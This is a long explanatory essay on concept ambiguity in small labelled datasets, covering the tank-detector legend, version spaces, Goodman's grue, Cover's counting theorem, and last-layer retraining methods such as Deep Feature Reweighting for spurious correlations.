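# Using pretrained models to list the concepts a small labelled dataset could mean

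## What does it mean for a few labels to leave a concept undetermined?

In supervised learning, a computer learns a category from examples that a person has labelled. For instance, a person might label each of a hundred photographs "tank" or "no tank". A training program then fits a rule that reproduces those labels and can also label new photographs. Several rules almost always fit a small set of examples. If every tank in the set is in sunshine and every empty forest is under cloud, then "contains a tank" and "is a bright picture" reproduce the labels equally well. The two rules give different answers only for photographs outside the set, such as one of a tank at dusk.

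One response is to get a list of the possible rules from a pretrained model, a network trained on broad data without this particular task in mind. Such a model can already distinguish many things in images, probably including tanks and sunshine. The labeller might see from the list that the examples were ambiguous. But the list might omit the intended concept if the model didn't learn it in training.

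### The tank story and its re-creation

The tanks come from an old piece of AI folklore. In Fraser's (1998) version, researchers working for the Pentagon took 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, trained a neural network on half of them and kept the other half in a vault. The network classified the vault photographs perfectly, but its answers were random on a new set that the Pentagon commissioned. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks all had cloudy skies and those without tanks had sunny ones, so the network had learned to classify photographs by the colour of the sky.

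Fraser added that the story might be apocryphal, and it almost certainly is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects conflicting versions going back to 1992. In some, the army wants to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in another the distinguishing clue is the angle of the shadows. The story probably grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

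This problem occurs in real datasets. In a large collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured calibration patches tend to appear with benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026), a paper on automatic concept discovery, inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that a classifier had got right, and the classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) recounts how a detector for collapsed lungs turned out to detect chest drains. These are the treatment for a collapsed lung, so detecting them is of little use in diagnosing one.

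Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the Oxford start-up Aligned AI, then actually built the tank detector in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, the reverse of the weather in Fraser's account. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on images and their captions, by continuing its training on these pictures. The resulting classifier separated the training pictures perfectly, but it failed to separate unlabelled pictures in which tanks and light were less strongly linked. In a random sample of 30 of those, the half it rated more tank-like had more pictures without a tank than with one.

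The company's algorithm also produced a second classifier, based on a different interpretation of the same labels. Leask and colleagues looked for the unlabelled pictures where the two classifiers disagreed most. Two pictures were enough to show the difference, one that only the first classifier rated as a tank and one that only the second did. The second classifier sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

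This is an attractive demonstration but rather thin evidence. The post does not describe the algorithm or report the number of pictures or an error rate. A reader who asked for technical details was promised a paper. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later published a method of this kind, with tests on other datasets, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The people who built the tank dataset also knew in advance which two properties it confused, whereas a labeller with a real problem does not.

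### Four cells, two of them empty

A small table shows what the labels settle and what they leave open.

| | Bright picture | Dark picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank** | labelled "tank" | no examples |
| **No tank** | no examples | labelled "no tank" |

A *concept hypothesis*, or candidate, is a rule for labelling all inputs that agrees with every label so far. The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in some chosen class that pass this test. Take the class of rules that depend only on the two properties in the table. Such a rule answers yes or no in each of four cells, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules. The labels fix the answers in two cells and leave the other two free, so 2² = 4 rules survive:

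- "tank"
- "bright"
- "tank and bright"
- "tank or bright"

Adding more photographs from the same two cells would not eliminate any of the four surviving rules, however many were added. The vault test in the story was worthless because its photographs came from the same two cells as the training photographs, and every surviving rule labels them correctly.

A single label from an empty cell narrows the possible rules much more. If the labeller marks a dark picture of a tank as "tank", that excludes the rules "bright" and "tank and bright". Two rules remain, and a label for a bright picture of an empty forest would decide between them. If "tank" and "bright" had been the only plausible rules, the label for the dark tank would have been enough.

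*Concept ambiguity* occurs when two or more plausible concept hypotheses fit the labels but disagree on some other input. "Tank or bright" is in the version space, but hardly anyone would set out to teach it. A larger class of rules would include even less plausible ones, such as "tank, unless the top-left pixel is exactly this shade of grey". If rules like these counted, every dataset would always be ambiguous, and a warning of ambiguity would be useless to the labeller.

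The property that the labeller meant is the *core feature*, and a property that merely correlates with it in the training data is a *spurious feature*. The tank pictures show *complete correlation*, meaning that the two features agree on every training example. Daniels and colleagues point out that most research on spurious features deals with the easier case where the training set has at least a few exceptions, such as dark tanks, and a training method can give them extra weight. Under complete correlation there are no exceptions, so identifying the core feature requires information other than the labels.

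### Gavagai, and asking what was meant

Willard Van Orman Quine described a more radical form of the puzzle in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is wholly unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts. In a passage reproduced in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine observes that the same situations would prompt the speaker's assent in each case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that nothing can ever settle which objects a speaker refers to. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) names a test of image models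 after the puzzle.

The labeller with the tanks has an easier problem than the linguist. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so pointing at more rabbits does not help the linguist choose between the translations. But a dark picture of a tank fits "tank" and not "bright", so labelling one is enough to tell which concept is meant. The hard part is noticing that the existing labels fit both concepts.

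An entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and mathematics, uses the term *inductive ambiguity* for this problem, in which more than one simple concept fits the data, even if some are much simpler than others. For the tank pictures, the entry lists "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" and "brighter pixels", of which the last is by far the simplest. A person who saw the labelled pictures might ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" The entry proposes that a learning system should likewise detect when several fairly simple boundaries separate the examples, and ask the user to choose between them instead of picking the simplest.

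Standard active learning works differently. The program asks people to label the inputs its current model is least certain about. Arbital's entry describes what would happen with the tanks. The system learns brightness first because it is simple. It then shows the user meaningless fields of pixels at middling brightness, and the user, who has no idea what is going on, labels them all "not a tank". The system concludes that a tank has to be very bright, so each query has made the boundary of the wrong concept more precise.

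*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains the same failure geometrically. If a model has learned a spurious feature, its confidence also depends on that feature. A very dark picture of a tank lies far from the brightness boundary, so the model confidently classifies it as "no tank" and the query procedure skips it. The procedure instead queries uncertain points that the model already classifies correctly and learns little from. One model's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to concept ambiguity, which becomes visible when a second candidate gives the dark tank the opposite label.

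### What counts as success

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the tank post, calls the wider project *concept extrapolation*. The primer by Franklin and colleagues starts from the premise that human concepts outside mathematics stand for bundles of correlated features, which sometimes stop occurring together. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked while a stopped heart reliably went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Once surgeons learned to restart hearts, the definition had to follow just one of these features. An AI police officer that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

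Armstrong splits the task into generating the possible extensions of a concept and choosing among them, and counts the first part alone as a good success. If the intended extension is on the list, a person can pick it out, or the system can act cautiously by satisfying several candidates together. If it is missing, feedback about the listed candidates cannot select it.

Whether the intended rule will usually turn up is conjecture. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. "Produce videos of happy people" fits that data perfectly. "Make actual people happy" is a somewhat worse explanation, but Armstrong expects a system with a decent model of the world to find it without much trouble, since it fits the videos far better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons do. He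 calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued similarly in a comment on the Arbital entry that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could infer what was going on, so the harder question is whether it would be motivated to ask.

### What a pretrained model supplies

A pretrained image model converts each picture into a list of numbers, typically several hundred of them. If an engineer uses these numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged, they are *frozen features*. (The fine-tuning in the tank demonstration did change the model.) Write *f(x)* for the features of picture *x*. A *linear probe* is a classifier that answers "tank" whenever

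*w · f(x) + b > 0*,

where *w* holds one weight for each feature and *b* is a single offset. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, which is quick and needs few examples.

The pictures are points in a space of several hundred dimensions, and the probe is a flat boundary through it. Suppose one direction in this space tracks tanks and another tracks brightness. When the two are completely correlated in the pictures, a boundary across either direction separates the labels, and so do many slanted boundaries between them. Ordinary training returns one of these boundaries, and high accuracy gives little assurance about which one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

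CLIP is a *vision-language model* (VLM). VLMs learn from images and text together, and can match images to words or, in other designs, write descriptions of them. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, 2023) explains that the two share one representation space because they were trained jointly. A picture of a tank and the phrase "a photo of a tank" should land near each other in that space, and the cosine of the angle between their vectors measures how well they match. A user can therefore rank pictures by a typed phrase without labelling any. A program can also score the labelled pictures against a long list of phrases and keep the phrases whose scores separate the pictures by label. Each phrase it keeps is a candidate meaning for the labels, in words a person can read.

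### The procedure and what it needs

These ingredients fit together into a procedure with four steps:

1. Propose candidate concepts, using the pretrained model.
2. Keep the candidates that agree with the labels.
3. Compare the survivors on unlabelled inputs and find those on which they disagree.
4. Show a person the disagreement and ask which candidate is right.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) describes a two-stage method. It first learns a diverse set of classifiers that all fit the labelled data but differ on new inputs, then selects one using extra information, such as a few new labels. Methods of this kind differ mostly in how they produce the candidates, which can come from the pretrained model's internal features, new probes on those features, or phrases. They work only if the list of candidates covers the intended concept, the candidates differ on some available input,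 and the method can discard candidates that fit the labels by accident.

*Coverage* means that the intended concept is among the proposals. The *concept inventory*, the set of concepts that a given method can propose from a given model, limits coverage. A *blind spot* is anything that the model does not encode, or encodes in a form that the method cannot reach. Blind spots are dangerous because they are hard to notice. If the method can propose "bright" but not "tank", only "bright" survives the second step, and the dataset looks unambiguous even though its labels fit both concepts.

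The third step also depends on which inputs are available. If the unlabelled pictures show only bright tanks and dark forests, then "tank" and "bright" agree on all of them. Daniels and colleagues call the share of new inputs on which the concepts disagree the *mix rate*. At a mix rate of 1%, a random batch of 100 pictures has about a 63% chance of containing at least one picture on which they disagree, and a batch of 300 has about a 95% chance. At a mix rate of zero, no batch will contain one, so someone has to make one on purpose. Arbital's entry suggests a person might do this when drawing is easier than explaining.

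Accidental fits cause the opposite problem, too many candidates. Daniels and colleagues concede that their classifiers may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still performing well on the labelled data. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But almost any fragment of a digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is enough to tell a zero from a one, so there are hundreds of usable features and as many ways to extend the labels. Unlabelled images reduce the candidates by showing which features vary independently. An image of a zero above a one shows that the upper and lower digits can differ, while the fragments within each digit still agree. Different features would matter if the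 images mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another. Armstrong describes the choice of just two features in the original images as "a human judgment of what features are important".

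## Why can the possible concepts not be listed without a prior?

The labels in the tank example left only four rules because each rule could depend only on tanks and brightness. Without that restriction, a rule can be any assignment of labels to pictures.

Suppose there are *q* classes and *m* unlabelled inputs. Each unlabelled input can take any of the *q* labels, whatever labels the others take. The number of labellings that fit the training data perfectly is therefore

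*q × q × … × q = qᵐ*.

With two classes and 30 unlabelled photographs, there are 2³⁰ possible labellings, or about 1.07 billion. The list's symmetry is a bigger problem than its length. Each photograph counts as a tank in exactly half of the labellings, so a vote among them always ends in a tie. If a person labels one more photograph, half of the labellings are ruled out, but the vote on every remaining photograph is still tied.

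Breaking the tie takes a *prior*, a weighting of the hypotheses that is in place before any labels arrive. A prior may exclude some rules outright or merely rank them. Bayes' rule shows why the labels can't replace it. If hypotheses *H₁* and *H₂* both reproduce the labels *D*, each gives those labels a probability of 1, so

*P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)*.

The labels don't change the odds between two candidate concepts that both fit them. The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem. *On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022) describes it as saying that a learner without prior knowledge can't reliably reduce its error until it has labels for more than half of all possible inputs.

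### Green and grue

The best-known example of such a tie comes from Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober asks what epistemic difference this leaves between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". By the equation above, any difference in their odds has to come from the prior.

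Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the vocabulary, so the date in its definition is not a good reason to reject it. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if examined before *t* and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", which also contains a date. Arbital's proposal to look for several fairly simple boundaries has the same difficulty. "Brighter pixels" is short and "tank" is extremely long in a vocabulary of pixel values, but they are about equally short in English.

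Goodman pointed out that every word his audience had heard so far came before the final sentence of the lecture, yet nobody expected this to hold for all the words still to come. As he put it, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." His answer was that a valid prediction continues the regularities that people's language has already picked out. This is somewhat disappointing as a justification of science, since it doesn't explain why our words should fit the facts about emeralds. It works better for the labeller's problem, where the aim is to find out what a person meant, because people's language habits are good evidence of that.

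### Similarity needs a weighting too

A learner that uses no explicit rules, and gives each new picture the label of the most similar old one, still needs a prior about which properties matter. Satosi Watanabe's theorem of the ugly duckling, which he proved and named in 1969, shows that if every possible property counts equally, any two distinguishable things have the same number of properties in common. The ugly duckling is then as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

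Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, and the tank table is a small case of it. Each of the 16 rules for the table's four kinds of picture counts as a property. A property that two kinds share must include both of them and may include or omit each of the other two, so any two kinds share 2² = 4 properties.

| Bright tank and dark tank share | Bright tank and dark forest share |
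|---|---|
| "tank" | "tank exactly when bright" |
| "tank or bright" | "bright or no tank" |
| "tank or dark" | "tank or dark" |
| "is a picture" | "is a picture" |

With *n* kinds, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Each member of the pair also has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks, so any two kinds share exactly a third of the properties that at least one of them has.

Blumson finds it surprisingly hard to defend the objection most people will make, that "tank exactly when bright" isn't a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong of the tank post) accepted that two properties of the same thing combine into a conjunction, but rejected disjunctions and negations. However, "tank" is logically equivalent to the disjunction "tank, or both tank and bright". Blumson shows that Armstrong's conditions together leave each thing with at most one property, so no two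 different things resemble each other at all.

Blumson keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. Logic puts few constraints on the weights. On Blumson's proposal, a disjunction never weighs more than its parts and a conjunction never weighs less. This would move "tank or bright" down a list of candidates, but it would put "tank and bright" at least as high as "tank", which doesn't help the labeller. Blumson also leaves open whether the weights reflect objective naturalness, as the philosopher David Lewis thought, or importance to people, as Goodman did.

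Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem. Both problems arise entirely from treating every predicate alike.

### Where a weighting could come from

Quine argued in a 1969 essay on natural kinds that no learner starts with equal weights. If an animal gets a reward for responding to a red circle, it will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Some such sense of similarity must be innate, he argued, because without it all stimuli would be equally alike and no habit could form. Natural selection would explain why this sense tends to suit the world. It is still fallible, since colour helps in finding food but scientists often regard it as superficial. Quine thought that people regroup things into better kinds as their theories improve.

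A pretrained model could also supply a spacing. Its training places some pictures close together in feature space and others far apart before anyone labels a tank. The training data and task determine these distances, much as evolution shaped the animal's spacing. The theory of natural latents addresses whether different learners should be expected to arrive at the same variables.

In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum argues that evidence alone doesn't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others, and that distinguishing natural properties from unnatural ones doesn't remove the problem. He is arguing against a philosophical view of evidence, but the worry also applies to pretrained models. A pretrained model adds information, but the labels can't show whether it is the right information for this labeller.

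Yuan points out that if two inputs have the same features, no classifier that receives only the features can tell them apart. If a model learns solely by predicting which of four rotations was applied to a picture, the task guarantees only that the model distinguishes those rotations. The model may well learn about tanks too, but the task doesn't require it. Yuan assumes an ideal model with unlimited data and computing power, so a larger training run on the same task wouldn't add a guarantee.

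### Frozen features do not shorten the list

In practice two different photographs almost never have exactly the same features, so that limit removes very few candidates. Restricting the rules to linear probes looks much stricter. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how strict it is. He counted the ways of labelling *n* points in *d* dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce:

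*C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]*.

The formula requires the points to be in *general position*, which means that no *d* or fewer of them are linearly dependent. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) states the theorem for points that have first passed through a feature map, as they do with frozen features. A probe's offset *b* adds one dimension.

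The tank table shows that restricting the rules to linear ones may achieve little. If each kind of picture has two coordinates, one for tank and one for brightness, then *d* is 3 with the offset, and *C(4, 3)* = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Linear probes can reproduce 14 of the 16 rules. The two exceptions are "tank exactly when bright" and its opposite, both of which the labels had already ruled out. The four rules that fit the labels are all linear, so the restriction eliminates none of them, even with perfect features for both properties.

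When *n* is at most *d*, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and *C(n, d)* = 2ⁿ. For 20 labelled images and a model with 768 features, the formula gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which is every possible labelling. Requiring a particular score on each image gives 20 linear equations in the probe's 768 weights, and these have a solution whenever the 20 feature vectors are linearly independent. A probe can then perfectly fit even labels assigned by coin toss. The pattern-recognition site 37steps concludes that such a fit gives no reason to expect correct labels on new objects, and advises against using more dimensions than training examples.

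Adding 300 unlabelled images makes the problem worse. The total of 320 images is still below 768, so every labelling of the 300 is compatible with the 20 labels, and 2³⁰⁰ candidates remain, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is the *qᵐ* of the counting argument, so the frozen features have not ruled out any candidates.

Cover's formula can be built up one point at a time, and that derivation shows how many labels it would take to change this. When a new image arrives, each labelling of the old ones extends to at least one label for it. It extends to both labels if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a point uses up one dimension, so *C(n, d−1)* labellings have this freedom, and

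*C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)*.

The ratio *C(n, d−1) / C(n, d)* is thus the share of labellings that leave the new image undecided. It is 1 for 20 images and 768 features, and still about a half with 2,304 labelled images, three per feature.

With enough images, linear probes can fit only a small share of the possible labellings. At *n* = 2*d*, here 1,536 images, a probe can fit exactly half of them. At 2,000 images, the share is below one in 10²⁴, according to the large-number approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. But a probe can still fit about 10⁵⁷⁷ labellings, which is too many to list.

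Real features may not be in general position. If they all lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 would replace 768 in the formula, and linear probes could still produce every labelling of 20 images. Many of the probes counted also use absurdly large weights to separate two nearly identical pictures. Linear probes often generalise well from a few labels because ordinary training avoids such solutions. The useful restriction therefore comes from both the features and the training method.

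### Restrictions that can shorten it

**Small weights.** The simplest extra restriction limits the length of the weight vector *w*, with the scores of the labelled examples fixed at +1 and −1. Suppose one feature is +1 for tanks and −1 otherwise, and another is +5 for bright pictures and −5 for dark ones. A probe for tanks alone needs a weight of 1, but a probe for brightness alone needs only 0.2, so a limit of 0.5 would rule out "tank" and keep "bright". The shortest vector that fits has weights of 1/26 for tank and 5/26 for brightness. It gives a dark tank a score of (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, which is a confident "no tank". Limiting the weights therefore amounts to assuming that the intended concept makes a large difference to the features.

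**Requiring a wide margin** shortens the list. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest labelled example. With the scores fixed as above, it is 1 divided by the length of *w*, so requiring a minimum margin is the same as limiting the length of *w*. If no feature vector is longer than *R* and the margin must be at least *γ*, then at most *R²/γ²* images can take every possible labelling. (If the feature vectors of *n* images are added, with a minus sign for each negative label, the sum has length at most *R√n* for some labelling, but a margin of *γ* on every image requires a length of at least *γn*.) With vectors of length 1 and a margin of 0.3, the limit is 11 images, so 20 images can no longer take all 1,048,576 labellings. This assumes that the concept leaves a gap between its two groups, which is doubtful for concepts that shade into their opposites, such as "old" or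 "blurry".

A method could instead limit each probe to one of the 768 features and a threshold. Each feature orders the 20 images, and a threshold can split that order in 40 ways, counting both choices of which side is positive. If the labels were random, the expected number of features that fit them would be 768 × 40 / 2²⁰, or about 0.03, so a single feature that fits is unlikely to be an accident. With only 10 labelled images, the expected number is 15. With 20 images and two features per probe, about 107 of the 294,528 possible pairs would be expected to fit random labels.

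This restriction assumes that the intended concept lines up with one or two of the model's features. It also brings back Goodman's problem. Rotating the axes of the feature space changes which probes use few features, even though the length of *w* and the margin stay the same. A concept that takes one feature on one set of axes may take hundreds on another, so the choice of axes needs a justification.

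These restrictions are still needed if we ask for diverse candidates, because a large, diverse set of hypotheses can contain no useful ones.

The list can also be limited to properties that can be described in words. With 10,000 phrases and a free threshold for each, random labels on 20 images would produce about 0.4 accidental fits on average, so the list stays short even with a large vocabulary. But Yuan's theorems show that, in the ideal case, a prompt can solve a task only if the model relates that prompt to every input exactly as the task requires. Training a small network on top of the model doesn't have this limit.

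Considering only concepts that have names follows Goodman's advice almost literally, since people coin words for the distinctions they use. This approach assumes that the intended concept has a name, that the name is in the vocabulary, and that the model matches the name to the right pictures. The first assumption is questionable, because people often use examples to teach concepts they can't put into words.

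## What does retraining the last layer show about the concepts a network holds?

A network trained on ambiguous data may not have learned the intended concept. It could have reproduced every label by learning brightness, and learned nothing about tanks. Last-layer retraining can check for this. An engineer keeps the rest of the network fixed and refits only the final linear layer, using new data in which the two concepts do not always coincide. If the new layer then classifies fresh pictures by the intended concept, the frozen features must have contained it.

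### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this check into a method for repairing classifiers, which they called Deep Feature Reweighting. Their main test case was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird". Waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. The method has four steps:

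1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away the final layer and freeze the rest, which leaves 2,048 features per image.
3. Collect a smaller labelled set with equally many images of each kind of bird on each background, so that the background gives no clue to the label.
4. Fit a new final layer on that set.

For Waterbirds, the last step used about 500 images, fewer than the number of features, so the fit needs a further restriction. Kirichenko and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights in a way that sets many of them to zero, which amounts to assuming that a few features are enough. They also averaged ten fits to different balanced subsets.

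They measured success by *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group. Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on nearly every exception to the usual pairing of label and spurious feature, because exceptions are rare.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
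|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

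In 2022 this was about as good as the best available method, which trained the whole network and needed the spurious feature labelled on every training example. Without the weight penalty, the Waterbirds figure was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The averages fell because the background helps classify images like those in the training set.

### The bird was outvoted

The result suggests that the original network had features for the bird but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this without refitting anything. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background were completely correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they put the same birds on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The original final layer could evidently use the bird features, but the background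 features usually outweighed them. They also found that the network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

The tank probe with the shortest weight vector, which confidently rejects a dark tank, behaves in the same way. At neutral brightness, only its tank weight of 1/26 affects the score, so the probe gives a tank a small positive score and classifies it correctly.

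Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, worked out where this preference comes from. Ordinary training of a probe favours short weight vectors. Split the variation in the features into uncorrelated directions, where direction *k* has variance *λₖ*, and let *vₖ* be the weight on that direction once it is rescaled to a variance of 1. The squared length of the weight vector is then

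*v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …*

A direction with 25 times the variance needs only a twenty-fifth of the squared weight to have the same effect on the output, so a fit that favours small weights favours that direction. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling all the directions to equal variance before the fit. On Waterbirds it raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe by 13.5 percentage points, without labels for which images were exceptions. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference. As Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that the high-variance feature is the spurious one, and negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not have high variance.

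Whitening also depends on the exceptions being there, even if nobody has to mark them. Holstege and colleagues derive the probe's limiting weights for simulated data with one core and one spurious feature, equally noisy relative to their size. With their settings, in which 10% of examples are exceptions, the formulas give the core feature an effect of about 0.97 on the score and the spurious feature about 0.02. As the exceptions disappear, both effects approach 0.50. A dark tank would then score about zero. That is better than a confident wrong answer, and might even serve as a warning, but it doesn't choose a concept. (If the two features rise and fall in exact step, as in the tank probe, the data vary in only one direction and whitening changes nothing.)

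### What happens without exceptions

The tank pictures have no exceptions, so the most relevant experiments are those where the correlation is complete. Kirichenko and colleagues removed all 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, trained the network, and then refitted the final layer on a balanced set that included exceptions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. The same procedure on CivilComments raised it from 8.4% to 66.5%. Their CelebA version is a weaker test because it removed only the blond men, so a network could still learn about hair from women with and without blond hair.

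They concluded that ordinary training extracts good core features even when it never sees an exception. I think the Waterbirds result shows something else.

 The network had not started from nothing. It had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many species of bird. Their own control experiments separate the two sources of features:

| Where the frozen features came from | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
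|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then the task's training set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The task's training set only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

A network whose features had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%, so nearly all of the 89.9% was available before the ambiguous training began. The remaining gap means little because the two refits used different images. A network trained only on Waterbirds did far worse, even though its training set included the exceptions. On CelebA, by contrast, ImageNet features were mediocre for hair colour, and training on the faces themselves helped a lot.

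The claim that a network trained on ambiguous data still learns the concept that isn't needed to fit the labels is separate from the claim that a broadly pretrained network, which never saw the ambiguous data, already has that concept. Listing concepts depends mostly on the second claim.

Networks that start from random weights give a cleaner test of the first claim. Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part images called Dominoes, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an image from a harder pair of classes in the bottom half: 7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck. Both halves always matched the label. Every network relied on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. After refitting the final layer on balanced images, the networks could classify the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles.

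A control in the paper's appendix weakens the evidence from even the successful cases. Networks were trained on the top digit alone, and their final layer was then refitted to classify the bottom half. Accuracy was 92.5% for 7 or 9, 92.1% for coat or dress and 61.4% for car or truck. Training on the full images clearly helped only for 7 or 9, where accuracy was 99%. For clothes and vehicles, the results were about the same. A network that had learned only to tell 0 from 1 could thus supply features for telling coats from dresses. High accuracy after refitting therefore shows that a concept can be recovered from the features, but not that the training taught it.

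Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, examined the vehicles more closely. The images combined a digit with a photograph, and the label was one of four classes. Digit 1 came only with cars and cats, and digit 2 only with trucks and dogs. Given the digit, the network had to tell vehicles from animals, but it never had to tell a car from a truck. On test images with the digits shuffled, it did just that:

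| | Correct class of four | Vehicle or animal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with matching digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| After refitting the final layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on the photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

Among answers that got "vehicle or animal" right, the share with the exact class was 51% at first, 70% after refitting and 89% for the network trained on photographs alone. Refitting closed about half of the gap, and Du suggests that the rest of the information was lost in the network's earlier layers. The images are artificial, and the digit only narrowed the label to two classes instead of fixing it. Even so, the network kept almost all of its ability to tell vehicles from animals, which the labels required, while losing much of its ability to identify the exact class, which they didn't require.

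### Why training neglects the second concept

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give a simple reason. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label on a share *λ* of the examples, and part of the network has already learned to predict the label from it as well as possible. That part gives the correct label a probability of *λ* on ordinary examples and 1 − *λ* on exceptions. The pressure to learn anything more from an example is proportional to the remaining error, so on average it is

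*λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)*.

Without a spurious correlation it would be ½, so the network learns the core feature from a signal 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) times as strong. This factor is 0.36 when *λ* is 0.9, about 0.04 when *λ* is 0.99, and zero when the correlation is complete. A real network never becomes perfectly confident in finite time, so a little signal remains, but it shrinks as the spurious rule improves.

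Qiu and colleagues also measured the two concepts separately. They built artificial data from strings of ±1, in which one set of positions determined the core feature and another determined the spurious feature. They refitted the final layer twice on balanced data, once to predict each feature. Most neurons specialised in one feature or the other. When the correlation was strong, the spurious feature stayed decodable long after the network had learned the core feature. Refitting for the core feature worked mainly by reducing the weights on neurons that specialised in the spurious feature. In image networks, too, few neurons had large weights in both fits.

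This separation matters, because refitting can drop a spurious neuron but can't unmix a neuron that combines both features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a simplified linear network in which such mixing does occur. Let *η²core* be the variance of the noise between the core feature and the label, and *η²spu* the corresponding variance for the spurious feature. Training loss is lowest when the core feature gets a share

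*α = η²spu / (η²core + η²spu)*

of the weight. If the core feature is the noisier of the two, perhaps because labellers sometimes misidentify the bird, most of the weight goes to the spurious feature. Refitting can scale the mixture up until the core part is strong enough, but this also scales up the spurious part, which is now pure noise. Ye and colleagues prove that the error after refitting stays within a factor of 1 + *η²core*/*η²spu* of the optimum when the core feature is less noisy. When it is much noisier, the error can be far above the optimum.

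If both features match the labels perfectly, as in the tank pictures, the formula becomes 0/0. Every split of the weight between the two features fits equally well, so the split the network learns depends on its starting point and the course of training.

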